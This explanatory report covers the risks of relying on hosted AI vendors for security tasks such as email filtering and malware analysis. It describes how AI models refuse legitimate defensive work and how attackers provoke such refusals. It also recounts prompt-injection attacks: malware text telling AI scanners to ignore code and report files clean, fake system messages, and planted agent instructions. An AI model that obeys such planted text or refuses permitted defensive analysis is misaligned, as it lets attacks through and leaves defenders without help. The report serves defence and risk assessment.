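# Relying on third-party AI vendors for security: what customers can and cannot see of how untrusted input is handled

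## How a hosted language model handles text from outsiders

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. A hosted model runs on a vendor's computers, and the customer's software sends it requests and receives answers over the internet. Many organisations now use hosted models for security work, such as filtering email, sorting alerts from security software, reviewing code or reading documents from strangers. All of these tasks expose the model to untrusted input, meaning text, files or images from people the customer has no reason to trust.

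The vendor runs the model, the filters around it and most of the logs. The customer therefore needs much less work and expertise to use the service, but cannot inspect how it processes hostile text. Customers often learn of a flaw only when the vendor or an outside researcher announces it.

This section and later ones use an invented example, in which an insurer pays $240,000 a year for a hosted assistant that reads 10,000 incoming emails a day. That is between six and seven cents an email, much less than a clerk's time would cost. About 20 of the daily emails, or one in 500, are malicious. The assistant flags the malicious ones, opens tickets for staff, and can search 40,000 stored messages for background on a case.

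### The path of one email

Suppose a stranger emails the insurer about a claim and attaches a PDF. The insurer's application builds a request containing instructions written by the insurer's staff, followed by the text of the email and its attachment. The application sends this request to the vendor, perhaps through a router, a service that passes requests to one of several companies running models. The vendor may then send the request to its sub-processors, the companies that handle customers' data on its behalf.

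Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how the office assistant Copilot Chat handles a prompt. A component called the orchestrator receives the prompt and coordinates safety checks throughout. The service may add results from a web search. It then sends the combined text to one or more models, stores the prompt and the response, runs further safety checks and returns the answer.

The input filter is the set of checks that run before the model. Vendors build these filters partly to stop customers from misusing the model, but they can also affect customers who do defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automated safeguards look for signs of suspicious cyber activity by API users, and past certain thresholds the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate defensive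 work, though it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a check can delay or withhold an answer. In Codex, the company's coding tool, a flagged request may go to an older model instead, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. An insurer that forwards emails containing attack code to the model could plausibly trigger such a filter, even though outsiders wrote the emails.

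The next step is retrieval, in which the service looks up other documents and adds them to the prompt. Copilot Chat cannot search an organisation's email by itself, but the fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot can. According to Microsoft's description of the product's architecture, it searches the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open, and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model runs. These permissions limit the service to messages the user can open, regardless of who wrote them. The insurer's 40,000 stored messages include old emails from outsiders, so text that an attacker sent in March can enter a prompt in June.

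The vendor also adds its own instructions. According to Voitanos, a consultant's blog, Copilot's orchestrator combines the user's prompt with a system prompt that the user never sees, which contains rules on what the model may do. OpenAI's explanation of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override.

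The model now produces its answer, often with the help of tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a request for it. The insurer's assistant has tools for searching the stored messages and opening a ticket. The model receives the result of each call as more text and continues from there, and it may repeat this several times for a single email. The answer then passes through an output filter. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft lists further retrieval at this stage, along with checks for security, compliance, privacy and responsible AI. Finally, the service writes its logs, and the insurer's application receives an answer that either flags the email or does not, and perhaps a new ticket.

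### One stream of text

The software converts everything into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and joins them in one sequence, so the model doesn't receive an email as an object separate from its instructions. The software puts role tags around each part to mark it as the vendor's or customer's instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool. Vendors train their models to give some roles more authority than others, and models are supposed to use a tool's output as information, not obey instructions in it. The model's own reasoning is in the same sequence. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the reasoning and the final answer are both plain text separated by marker tokens, and that a parser splits them apart afterwards.

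Indirect prompt injection exploits this arrangement by placing instructions in content the model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The stranger's PDF might contain a line, in white type on a white page, telling the assistant to classify the message as harmless or to copy other customers' messages into a ticket. The attacker needs only the address of a mailbox, not an account with the insurer or the vendor.

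Role tags ought to prevent this, but they often fail. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when it was correctly tagged, 83% when the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as a user's message, so the style of the text outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In another test, forged text written to sound like the model's reasoning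 succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% once the researchers rephrased it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but the experiments give a mechanism for the failures.

The way the vendor's server encodes role tags still matters. An attacker can type the characters of a role tag into an email. The server may convert them into the single reserved token that marks a real change of speaker, or split them into fragments like ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encodings on four families of models with public weights. On three of them, splitting the forged tags lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points, because the model could still infer from the wording that a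 new turn had supposedly begun. When its reasoning was suppressed, the difference grew to 50 points.

The request, the text and the audit log look the same to a customer under either encoding. The customer cannot find out by testing which one is in use, because an interface that accepts only text gives no control over the tokens. The usual protective setting also has gaps. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the models, the setting did not affect the special tokens that surround tool output, which is where an agent encounters outsiders' text. A careful vendor can close this route, but the customer would have to take the vendor's word for it. The imitation of style that Ye and colleagues describe would still be possible.

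### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, doubted that engineers will eventually repair this defect. The title compares prompt injection with an attack nearly 30 years old, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command, whatever the data contains.

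David C argues in a post that prompt injection cannot be fully fixed in language models, because a model has no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token. In one example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can train the model to prefer the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases, but these methods all impose a distinction that the model does not inherently make. The post therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The post says that conventional software with this flaw can be repaired, but a language model cannot. It advises reducing the likelihood and impact of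 attacks, distrusting any product that claims to "stop" them, and reconsidering the use of a model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) place prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection and cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in web pages), and argue that attacks on web applications and on models follow the same underlying mechanisms. This grouping helps a security team apply what it already knows about untrusted input. But the remedies they propose, which include checking the meaning of inputs, isolating outputs and monitoring, do not protect a model the way parameterised queries protect a database, and they list hostile natural-language instructions among the unresolved challenges. On whether a model can be secured, which is what a buyer cares about, they differ little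 from those who treat prompt injection and SQL injection as separate problems. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in *Agentic AI and Security*, is blunter than either side: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

The Centre's argument establishes that models lack a built-in boundary and that nobody can therefore guarantee perfect resistance, but not how often a well-trained model behind good filters will fail. David C writes only that it is "very possible" that the problem will never be totally mitigated. How often attacks succeed has to be measured, usually as an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that made the model do what the attacker wanted.

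### What the customer sees and what only the vendor sees

FINOS's *Information Leaked To Hosted Model*, a risk framework for the financial industry, describes using a hosted model as a two-way trust boundary, where customers should trust neither input nor output by default. It warns that customers may have no clear view of how hosted models process, retain or sanitise input.

Customers get records, and some are quite detailed. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log for its Copilot products records who used the assistant and when, which files and emails it opened, and the model's name and version. It also has yes-or-no fields for whether a jailbreak (an attempt to make the model break its safety rules) was detected, and whether an injection was detected in a particular document. Microsoft (2026) calls this kind of record "metadata-first". TechInformed reports from the company's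 playbook for investigators that the log omits the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators must fetch with other tools, and that a positive jailbreak field is a reason to investigate rather than confirmation of an attack. A negative field is also inconclusive, because the detector may have missed an attack.

The model's intermediate steps are harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for reasoning tokens but cannot see them, though they can learn how many the model used and, for some models, request a summary. Customers also have little view of what the vendor's own staff do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists, among its types of attacker, the insider or operator with privileged access to prompts, logs, model versions and settings.

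| Part of the service | What the customer can see | What only the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | The text sent and the text returned | The exact tokens the model received |
| Instructions | The customer's own, plus public documentation | The full hidden instructions |
| Filters | A yes-or-no field, a delay or a missing answer | The rules, scores and thresholds |
| Intermediate steps | Documents opened; in some services, a summary and a token count | The raw reasoning |
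| Staff access | The vendor's written commitments | Who actually opened which prompts and logs |
| Other customers | Whatever the vendor chooses to publish | Attacks on them, and whether those attacks worked |

Details differ between vendors, and a customer that builds its own application around a bare model sees more than one that buys a finished product. The last row also contains the best reason for trusting a vendor. A vendor that sees attacks on thousands of customers can recognise a campaign even if the insurer receives only one email from it, and can fix the service for everyone at once.

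### Two ways of depending on a model

How much this matters depends on the task. A security-critical function is a task whose wrong result or absence lets an attacker in, exposes protected data or disables a defence. Rewording a press release is ordinarily not security-critical, but flagging malicious email is, because a wrong result lets an attacker's message reach an employee and an outage removes the check.

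Models enter security-critical functions in two different ways, one of which is as a defence. For example, Microsoft's audit documentation lists a Copilot inside its Defender security software, which an analyst can ask to investigate an alert and summarise what happened. The danger in this use is that the model misses an attack or dismisses it as harmless.

In the other case, the model reads hostile text while it has access to something valuable. The same documentation covers a Copilot in the email program Outlook that summarises long threads. Customers don't buy it as a security product, but outsiders can send it text, and the harm depends on what the assistant can access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let a single email make Microsoft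 365 Copilot leak a user's data, was a failure of this kind. David C relays the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An insurer would not let a stranger search its stored correspondence, so under this rule the assistant would lose its search tool whenever it opened a stranger's email.

The hypothetical insurer depends on its assistant in both ways, and a single email can cause both failures. The assistant has already read any malicious email it fails to flag, and it has access to 40,000 stored messages.

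## Deciding which security functions may depend on an outside model

Organisations consider hosted models for email filtering, alert triage (sorting alarms from security software by urgency), malware analysis, code review and decisions about who gets access to what. A customer needs to split each function into its actions and judge them one at a time. The insurer's assistant, for example, flags emails, opens tickets and searches stored messages, and a mistake in flagging does a different kind of harm from a mistake in searching.

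### Five questions to ask of each action

The first consideration is who supplies the input. Strangers write much of the email an insurer receives, and attackers write all of the malware that an analyst examines. Alert triage is also exposed, even though its data comes from the organisation's own machines, because an attacker picks many of the file names, web requests and login names in the logs. Where outsiders can write any part of the input, the customer should expect some of them to write text intended to manipulate the model.

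The model's authority matters just as much. It may only advise a person, it may act once a person approves, or it may act alone. Its authority also includes what it can read. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, compares systems by design choices that include the origin of the prompt and the model's access to resources.

The decision also depends on whether staff can undo an error. They can release a harmless email from quarantine an hour later but cannot recall a customer's file once an attacker has a copy. Some errors are reversible only for a while. Reopening a wrongly closed alert, for example, helps only if somebody notices the error before the intruder has finished.

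An independent check after the model can catch some of these errors in time, but it has to cover the items the model passed as well as those it flagged. If the insurer's staff read only the flagged emails, they will find false alarms but not missed attacks.

The last question is how long the function can be unavailable and what happens to the work in the meantime. The insurer receives about 1,670 emails in an average four hours, and roughly three of them are malicious. During a four-hour outage, the mail server can either hold the emails until the assistant is back, which delays them, or deliver them unchecked, which lets the malicious ones through.

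An outside model should not act alone when outsiders write its input, staff cannot undo its errors and no independent check follows. Changing one of these conditions may make the arrangement acceptable. For example, a one-day wait before a new permission takes effect gives staff time to cancel a wrong one.

It also helps to let the model add restrictions but not remove them. Suppose the insurer's assistant can quarantine messages but cannot release anything that an ordinary mail filter has stopped. An attacker who misleads the assistant must still get past the filter, so the insurer is no worse off than it would be without the assistant, provided the assistant has no access to anything else.

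For the five functions, typical answers look like this, though an organisation's own circumstances can change them:

| Function | Who supplies the input | Can staff undo an error? | Independent check | Tolerable absence | Reasonable role for an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Strangers | Yes for a quarantined email, no for one that an employee has acted on | Ordinary mail filter, attachment scanner | Hours, if the server can hold mail | Quarantine, but not release or delete |
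| Alert triage | Partly attackers, through the logs | Only if someone notices in time | Fixed rules for severe alerts, samples of closed ones | Hours | Rank alerts and close only minor ones |
| Malware analysis | Attackers | Until someone runs the file | Signatures, behaviour in an isolated machine | About a day | Explain the file and add suspicion, but not clear it |
| Code review | Staff, outside contributors, authors of packages | Mostly, before release | Tests, conventional scanners, a human reviewer | Days | Comment, but not approve alone |
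| Access decisions | The person who wants access | Staff can revoke a permission but not recover copied data | Fixed rules, the owner of the data | Minutes to hours | Recommend, while rules or people decide |

By these tests, the insurer can let its assistant flag email as long as an ordinary filter runs alongside it. The insurer should stop the assistant from searching stored messages while it reads email from a stranger, because a leak can't be undone and nobody checks each search. The rule that David C relays also requires this.

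### Five ways the dependence fails

Besides the ordinary mistakes any tool makes, a customer that depends on an outside model faces five specific failures. The most obvious is indirect prompt injection, in which the text the model is examining can mislead it into marking a malicious item as safe or using its tools on the attacker's behalf.

The model can also refuse legitimate security work when the vendor's safeguards against criminals mistakenly block a defender. An attacker can deliberately trigger a refusal by adding material that the model will not process.

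Changes to the model can also cause failures. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists "instability under change" as one of six categories of risk. Vendors release new versions with different abilities and weaknesses, which can change how a product built on the model behaves even when nobody has touched the product's own code. A test the insurer ran in January may therefore be out of date by June.

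The service can become unavailable, because of a technical fault or because the vendor withdraws access. It can also leak the data it reads. A misled model may send data to an attacker, but data can also leak without an attack. Moia and colleagues mention a past flaw in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details. Zhou describes a less noticeable kind of leak, in which logs keep sensitive prompts for longer than the customer has authorised.

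Customers notice some of these failures much sooner than others. An outage is obvious, and so is a refusal if the surrounding software reports it. But a misled model returns an answer that looks like any other, and a changed model may do so for months. A leak on the vendor's side may go unnoticed until the vendor announces it. The independent check therefore matters more than the model's general reputation, particularly for email and malware.

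### Malware that addresses its examiner

In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malware prototype containing text meant to make an AI model judge the file harmless. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of its kind. The attempt failed against the models the researchers reported on. The sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment, and they could only guess at its author's motives.

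A year later the technique appeared in working malware. In June 2026 attackers put a credential-stealing program called Hades into packages on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers get components. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, and then 23 more package versions. The program searched developers' machines for passwords, access tokens and cloud keys. Its main file began with a block of text that had no effect on the program and that only an AI model examining the file would act on.

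Researchers describe this text in two ways. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), which cites the security company StepSecurity, it contained instructions to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Socket's researchers found a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, probably meant to make the model refuse the whole file. The researchers may have examined different variants, or the text may have served both purposes. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage that describes both fake system instructions and material that triggers safety policies.

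Both methods can let the package through. If the scanning software counts "refused to analyse" as "nothing found", a refusal is as useful to the attacker as a false clean verdict. Zscaler advises that a scanner escalate any file without a verdict, including one that the model refused to analyse on safety grounds. A customer can often apply this rule in its own software without help from the vendor.

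A more elaborate attempt appears in Mac malware from a group that SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links with high confidence to North Korea. The malware copies browser data and the file in which macOS stores passwords, and it gives its operator remote control. It also contains 38 fake system messages reporting expired sessions, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures, in a format that imitates the one an AI analysis tool might use for its own prompts. SentinelLABS concludes that they were meant to make the tool abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. A month after somebody uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, none of its static engines (which inspect a file without running it) detected the malware. That is a failure of conventional scanning, and it doesn't show that the fake messages deceived any model.

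Attackers have also targeted AI coding assistants through shared code. On June 5, 2026, someone using a contributor's stolen account added four configuration files, each for a different programming environment, to a Microsoft project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three would run a malicious script when a developer opened the project, and the fourth gave instructions to the AI agent in the code editor Cursor. Zscaler reports that GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories across four organisations. Reviewers tend to treat such files as harmless settings, and scanners that check published packages do not examine them.

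The reports don't show how much harm the deception itself caused. The GitHub attack led to disabled repositories, but most of the files planted there were ordinary scripts. Hades belongs to a family of related attacks that had affected 473 package files since the start of June, by Socket's count, but the credential theft did not depend on fooling an AI scanner. None of these reports names a security product that the planted text fooled. This is only weak reassurance, because a scanner that wrongly clears a file raises no alarm and leaves its owner little reason to investigate. The reports establish that capable attackers consider the trick worth including, but not how often it works.

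A much more expensive failure involved no planted text. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin. According to *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, the tools missed a flaw in how two parts of the software worked together, and attackers later used it to steal more than $100 million. Thieves can take bitcoin within minutes and the owners usually cannot get it back, so the table's advice against letting a model approve code alone is especially important for software that protects bitcoin.

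### The Binance theft

An organisation that builds such tools itself can still have them used against it. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had the resources to build its own. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) credits it with more than 100 AI models for fighting fraud, which blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange using, among other things, one of its own AI tools.

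The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, wanted to install an AI coding tool. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), the engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common installation program. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with.

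In September the attackers posed as an employer and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware after several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers and removed 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

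According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, the thieves were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after the first transfer. About $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, but the thieves still held about $3.45 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

The AI tool was one of several steps in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists the others as a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model". Segal says the new part is that the victim's own AI tool helped the attacker reach more computers. A company with a different internal tool of similar reach might have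 suffered the same theft.

The case is a reason not to sort tools only by whether they come from outside. An attacker was able to use Binance's own tool to reach other engineers' machines, and the question about authority would have applied no matter who built it. "Internal" may also describe only part of such a tool, since companies often build their own software around a vendor's model. Owning the tool probably did help Binance afterwards. Within five days of the theft, it published a timeline covering five months, which would have been harder if the evidence had been on a vendor's computers.

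### The case for relying on a vendor

Most organisations cannot afford engineers and models like Binance's, and their alternative to a vendor is a small team with little time. A vendor sees attacks on all its customers, can repair the service centrally, and can employ people to study attacks full-time.

The Hades attack gives some support to this argument. Attackers published six malicious versions of widely used biology packages in under a minute. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) states that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and it does not show what happened to customers who downloaded a package before then. But an insurer's staff would be very unlikely to find the packages that quickly. Security vendors also produced most of the public evidence about malware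 aimed at AI tools. They have products to sell, but few of their customers could have analyzed the samples themselves.

Central repair carries a risk because a harmful change can also reach every customer at once. In March 2026 attackers tampered with the distribution of Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that many software teams use to look for known weaknesses. According to Zscaler, automated systems that fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version downloaded and ran the attackers' program. One early victim was LiteLLM, a library that other software uses to call language models, and the attackers then put a malicious file into a LiteLLM release. Trivy is a conventional program, but a hosted model concentrates risk in a similar way. An attacker can open an account with the vendor, rewrite a malicious email until the model passes it, and send it to every organisation that uses the same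 service.

The vendor's view across many customers helps less against this kind of attack, because a vendor learns from attacks that somebody detects. If the model clears the same email for 1,000 customers, the vendor has 1,000 records marking it as harmless and may have nothing to investigate until one of those customers reports a loss. The vendor can then protect the other 999 faster than they could protect themselves.

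The argument for vendors seems strong for the insurer's average day. It is weaker for the rare day when someone has found an attack that works against the shared model, and a vendor's average detection rate gives almost no information about that day. The customer can prepare by keeping a second check that does not fail for the same reason.

### Working the insurer's numbers

Suppose the assistant detects 95% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it catches 19 of the 20 malicious emails that arrive and flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Staff therefore receive about 119 flags a day, of which 19 (16%) are correct.

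The low figure comes from the rarity of malicious email, known as the base rate. If p is the share of emails that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.002, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, this is 0.0019 / 0.01188, or 16%. Raising detection to 99% increases it only to about 17%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% increases it to 66%. A buyer who compares products by detection rate alone can easily miss the false-alarm rate, which determines how much work the product creates.

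At three minutes per flag, a clerk needs about six hours a day to review 119 flags. Five out of six are false alarms, and a clerk who comes to expect this may start dismissing flags without reading them properly. The assistant also misses one malicious email a day, or 365 a year, and even a perfectly attentive clerk never sees these.

A second check on all incoming email can reduce that number. The chance that both checks miss an attack is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses an attack the first has missed. If each misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. About 18 of the 7,300 malicious emails the insurer receives in a year would then get past both.

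Two checks built on the same model may make the same mistakes. In the worst case, every email that gets past one also gets past the other, so together they miss 5%, or 365 emails a year. If half of the emails that get past one also get past the other, they miss 2.5%, or about 180. In either case, the insurer would pay for two products and get far less protection than it would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

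Independence can also increase false alarms. If either check can flag an email and their false alarms are independent too, harmless emails produce about 199 flags a day instead of 100. The insurer could quarantine the extra flagged emails and let employees ask for missing messages, but someone would still have to handle the extra flags.

Few pairs of checks are fully independent. Zhou notes that researchers have found attacks that transfer from one model to another, so buying a second model from a different vendor reduces shared weaknesses but does not eliminate them. A check that uses a different method should do better against planted text. Schneier relays a finding by Socket's researchers that the text in Hades has no effect on conventional detection, such as rules that match known code or monitoring of what a program does when it runs. Those methods also miss some attacks, as the undetected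 Apple malware shows, but an attacker has to get past them separately.

Two security products with different brand names may send their text to the same model, run by the same vendor. One outage would then disable both, and one misleading email might get past both. Before the insurer counts them as two checks, it needs each supplier to name the model it uses and the company that runs it.

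## Finding out which companies see the text and hold the keys

A supplier that names its model and the company running it has usually named only some of the companies that handle a customer's text. The text of one email may also pass through a router, sit on a cloud company's computers and end up in a testing company's files. Several of these companies may also hold credentials, such as passwords and API keys (long strings that a program presents in place of a password). Someone who steals a credential can reach data that nobody sent to a model.

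In October 2026 attackers broke into the inference provider Fireworks AI, and three of its customers, Uber, Cursor and Notion, then reported losing data. All three had given Fireworks text or keys, though none was using it to defend against attackers.

### Mapping one feature

The customer can trace a real request through each AI feature and list every company that receives any of the text. The customer then records what text each company receives, which credentials it holds, what else those credentials open, and who can cut off its access. The last entry should name a person or team, because access may have to be cut off at night.

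Besides the product vendor, the companies that see the text or hold the keys may include a service that routes requests, the inference provider that runs the model, and the cloud host that owns the computers. Many vendors publish a list of sub-processors that covers some of these companies, but it may omit those that hold only credentials or only text the vendor considers anonymous.

Customers can easily overlook the cloud host because it seems only to rent out machines. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a fault in Vertex AI, the service through which Google offers its own and other developers' models. In September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients. The fault affected certain third-party models but not Google's own. A customer that had recorded only the model's developer would have had no reason to read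 Google's bulletin.

Even an outside tool that never receives a prompt may hold data useful to an attacker. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, which analysed visits to the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. OpenAI reported that the data identified some of those customers and a limited number of ChatGPT users, but included no chats, passwords or API keys. An attacker could still use the data to send convincing fake emails to people who manage API accounts.

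Some credentials don't appear in a customer's list of keys. Cloud services let a customer create a role that trusts another company's account, and anyone who controls that account can then enter the customer's environment. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who entered several customers' cloud environments this way between October 14 and 26, 2026, using credentials from an account associated with the data-platform company Qubole. The attacker collected secrets, read stored files and tested further credentials found there. A customer that searched only for keys it had issued to Qubole would have missed the role.

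Credentials are a sensible place to start, because the customer can find most of them in its own cloud accounts, mail server and password store. The customer depends largely on the product vendor to learn which other companies receive the text.

### Routers

A router needs the same scrutiny as an inference provider. Encryption protects the text between the customer and the router, and between the router and the provider, but the router handles the text unencrypted. It can therefore keep a copy and change the question or the answer.

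A changed answer is especially dangerous when the model uses tools. Suppose the insurer's model writes a request to open a ticket, and a dishonest router replaces it with a request to search the stored messages for bank details. The insurer's application runs the search because it can't detect the change, since ordinary answers carry no signature from the model's developer. The router reads the results when the application sends them back to the model.

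Researchers who studied routers in 2026 found that some read or altered the traffic passing through them. The findings don't show how likely any particular established service is to do this. A customer can send the same test request directly and through the router and compare the answers, but a router that interferes only with selected requests would probably pass this test.

An honest router also attracts thieves because it may hold keys for many inference providers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes a forecast by Google's threat researchers that criminals will exploit flaws in "model routing middleware". The March attack on LiteLLM had already shown that software for calling models can carry malicious code.

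The router also decides which provider receives the text. If it can choose among eight, the customer needs to either list all eight on the map or use a setting that limits the choice. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the security company Dragos found some providers storing prompts sent to endpoints offered with zero data retention, and that the router OpenRouter then delisted 125 such endpoints. OpenRouter removed them for all its customers at once, which few of those customers could have done for themselves. A router can also send requests to another provider during an outage. For a security-critical function, a customer can keep some of this benefit by limiting the router to a short list of approved providers.

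### Features that existing suppliers add later

A supplier that a company approved years ago can add an AI feature that sends the company's text somewhere new. The original review may have covered a calendar or ticketing system with no model in it. A product that already has AI can also start sending text to another provider when it adds a new function.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how easy such a function can be to overlook. Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run some of the models in its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use Notion AI. Someone reviewing the chat assistant might well not think to ask where a usage report gets its data.

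To catch these changes, someone has to read suppliers' release notes and notices of new sub-processors, and check the administrator settings every month or so. A contract can require advance notice, but notices often go to whoever signed the contract, who may not know that the security team needs them. Where the settings allow it, the customer should leave a new AI feature off until someone has added it to the map.

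### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks, founded in 2022, has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig. David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) has the fullest public timeline, based on the companies' own notices and filings with state attorneys general. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, adds a date from Uber's investigation. Cursor gives its own account in *An update on our recent security incident*.

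| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and begins containment | Fireworks, via David |
| October 7 | An attacker uses stolen credentials to reach Uber's data | Uber's filing in Iowa, via David |
| October 9 | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts the connection | Uber's filing in Iowa, via David |
| October 13 | The investigation establishes that the attacker reached Uber's data | Uber, via Deccan Chronicle |
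| October 23 | Criminals attack a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines | Fireworks, via Greig |
| October 24 | The attacker uses that company to reach Fireworks' development machines | Fireworks, via Greig |
| October 29 | Cursor's marketplace serves a malicious extension for about 11 hours | Cursor |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data | Notion |
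| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that they may have accessed customers' data | Notion |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirms the final affected dataset | Notion |
| November 9 | Notion contacts affected customers, and Fireworks publishes a wider account | Notion, Greig |
| November 10 | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | Uber, via David |

According to David, Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the attacker had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and evaluation jobs are test runs that measure a model's performance. The variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said it had no evidence at the time that the attacker had reached customers' datasets or inference traffic.

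According to the November 9 update, investigators from Palo Alto Networks, whom Fireworks had hired, found that the attacker had also reached account and billing information. For a limited set of customers, the losses included secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The second intrusion added to the damage. Fireworks attributed the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. By mid-November, the company had not explained how the attacker first got Fireworks' internal credentials.

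CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that the attacker entered a cloud storage account that Uber itself had created for the provider's work. The account contained images of driver's licences, from which the attacker extracted names, home addresses, birth dates and licence numbers. The attacker's credentials were valid, so they didn't trigger Uber's alarms. Uber said the credentials gave no access to its other systems, which suggests that keeping the storage account separate limited the damage.

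The first counts were far too low. In *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, Stan (2026) added up filings in three states and got 7,870 people, about a nineteenth of the later total. Stan also wrote that it was unclear why an inference provider had licence data. One possible reason is that Uber trains and runs custom models on Fireworks' platform, according to a July press release (Fireworks, 2026). Neither company has said publicly that the licences were for training.

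Fireworks found the misuse on October 6, the attacker reached Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. A warning on October 6 might have let Uber close the account before the attacker reached its data, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were in danger.

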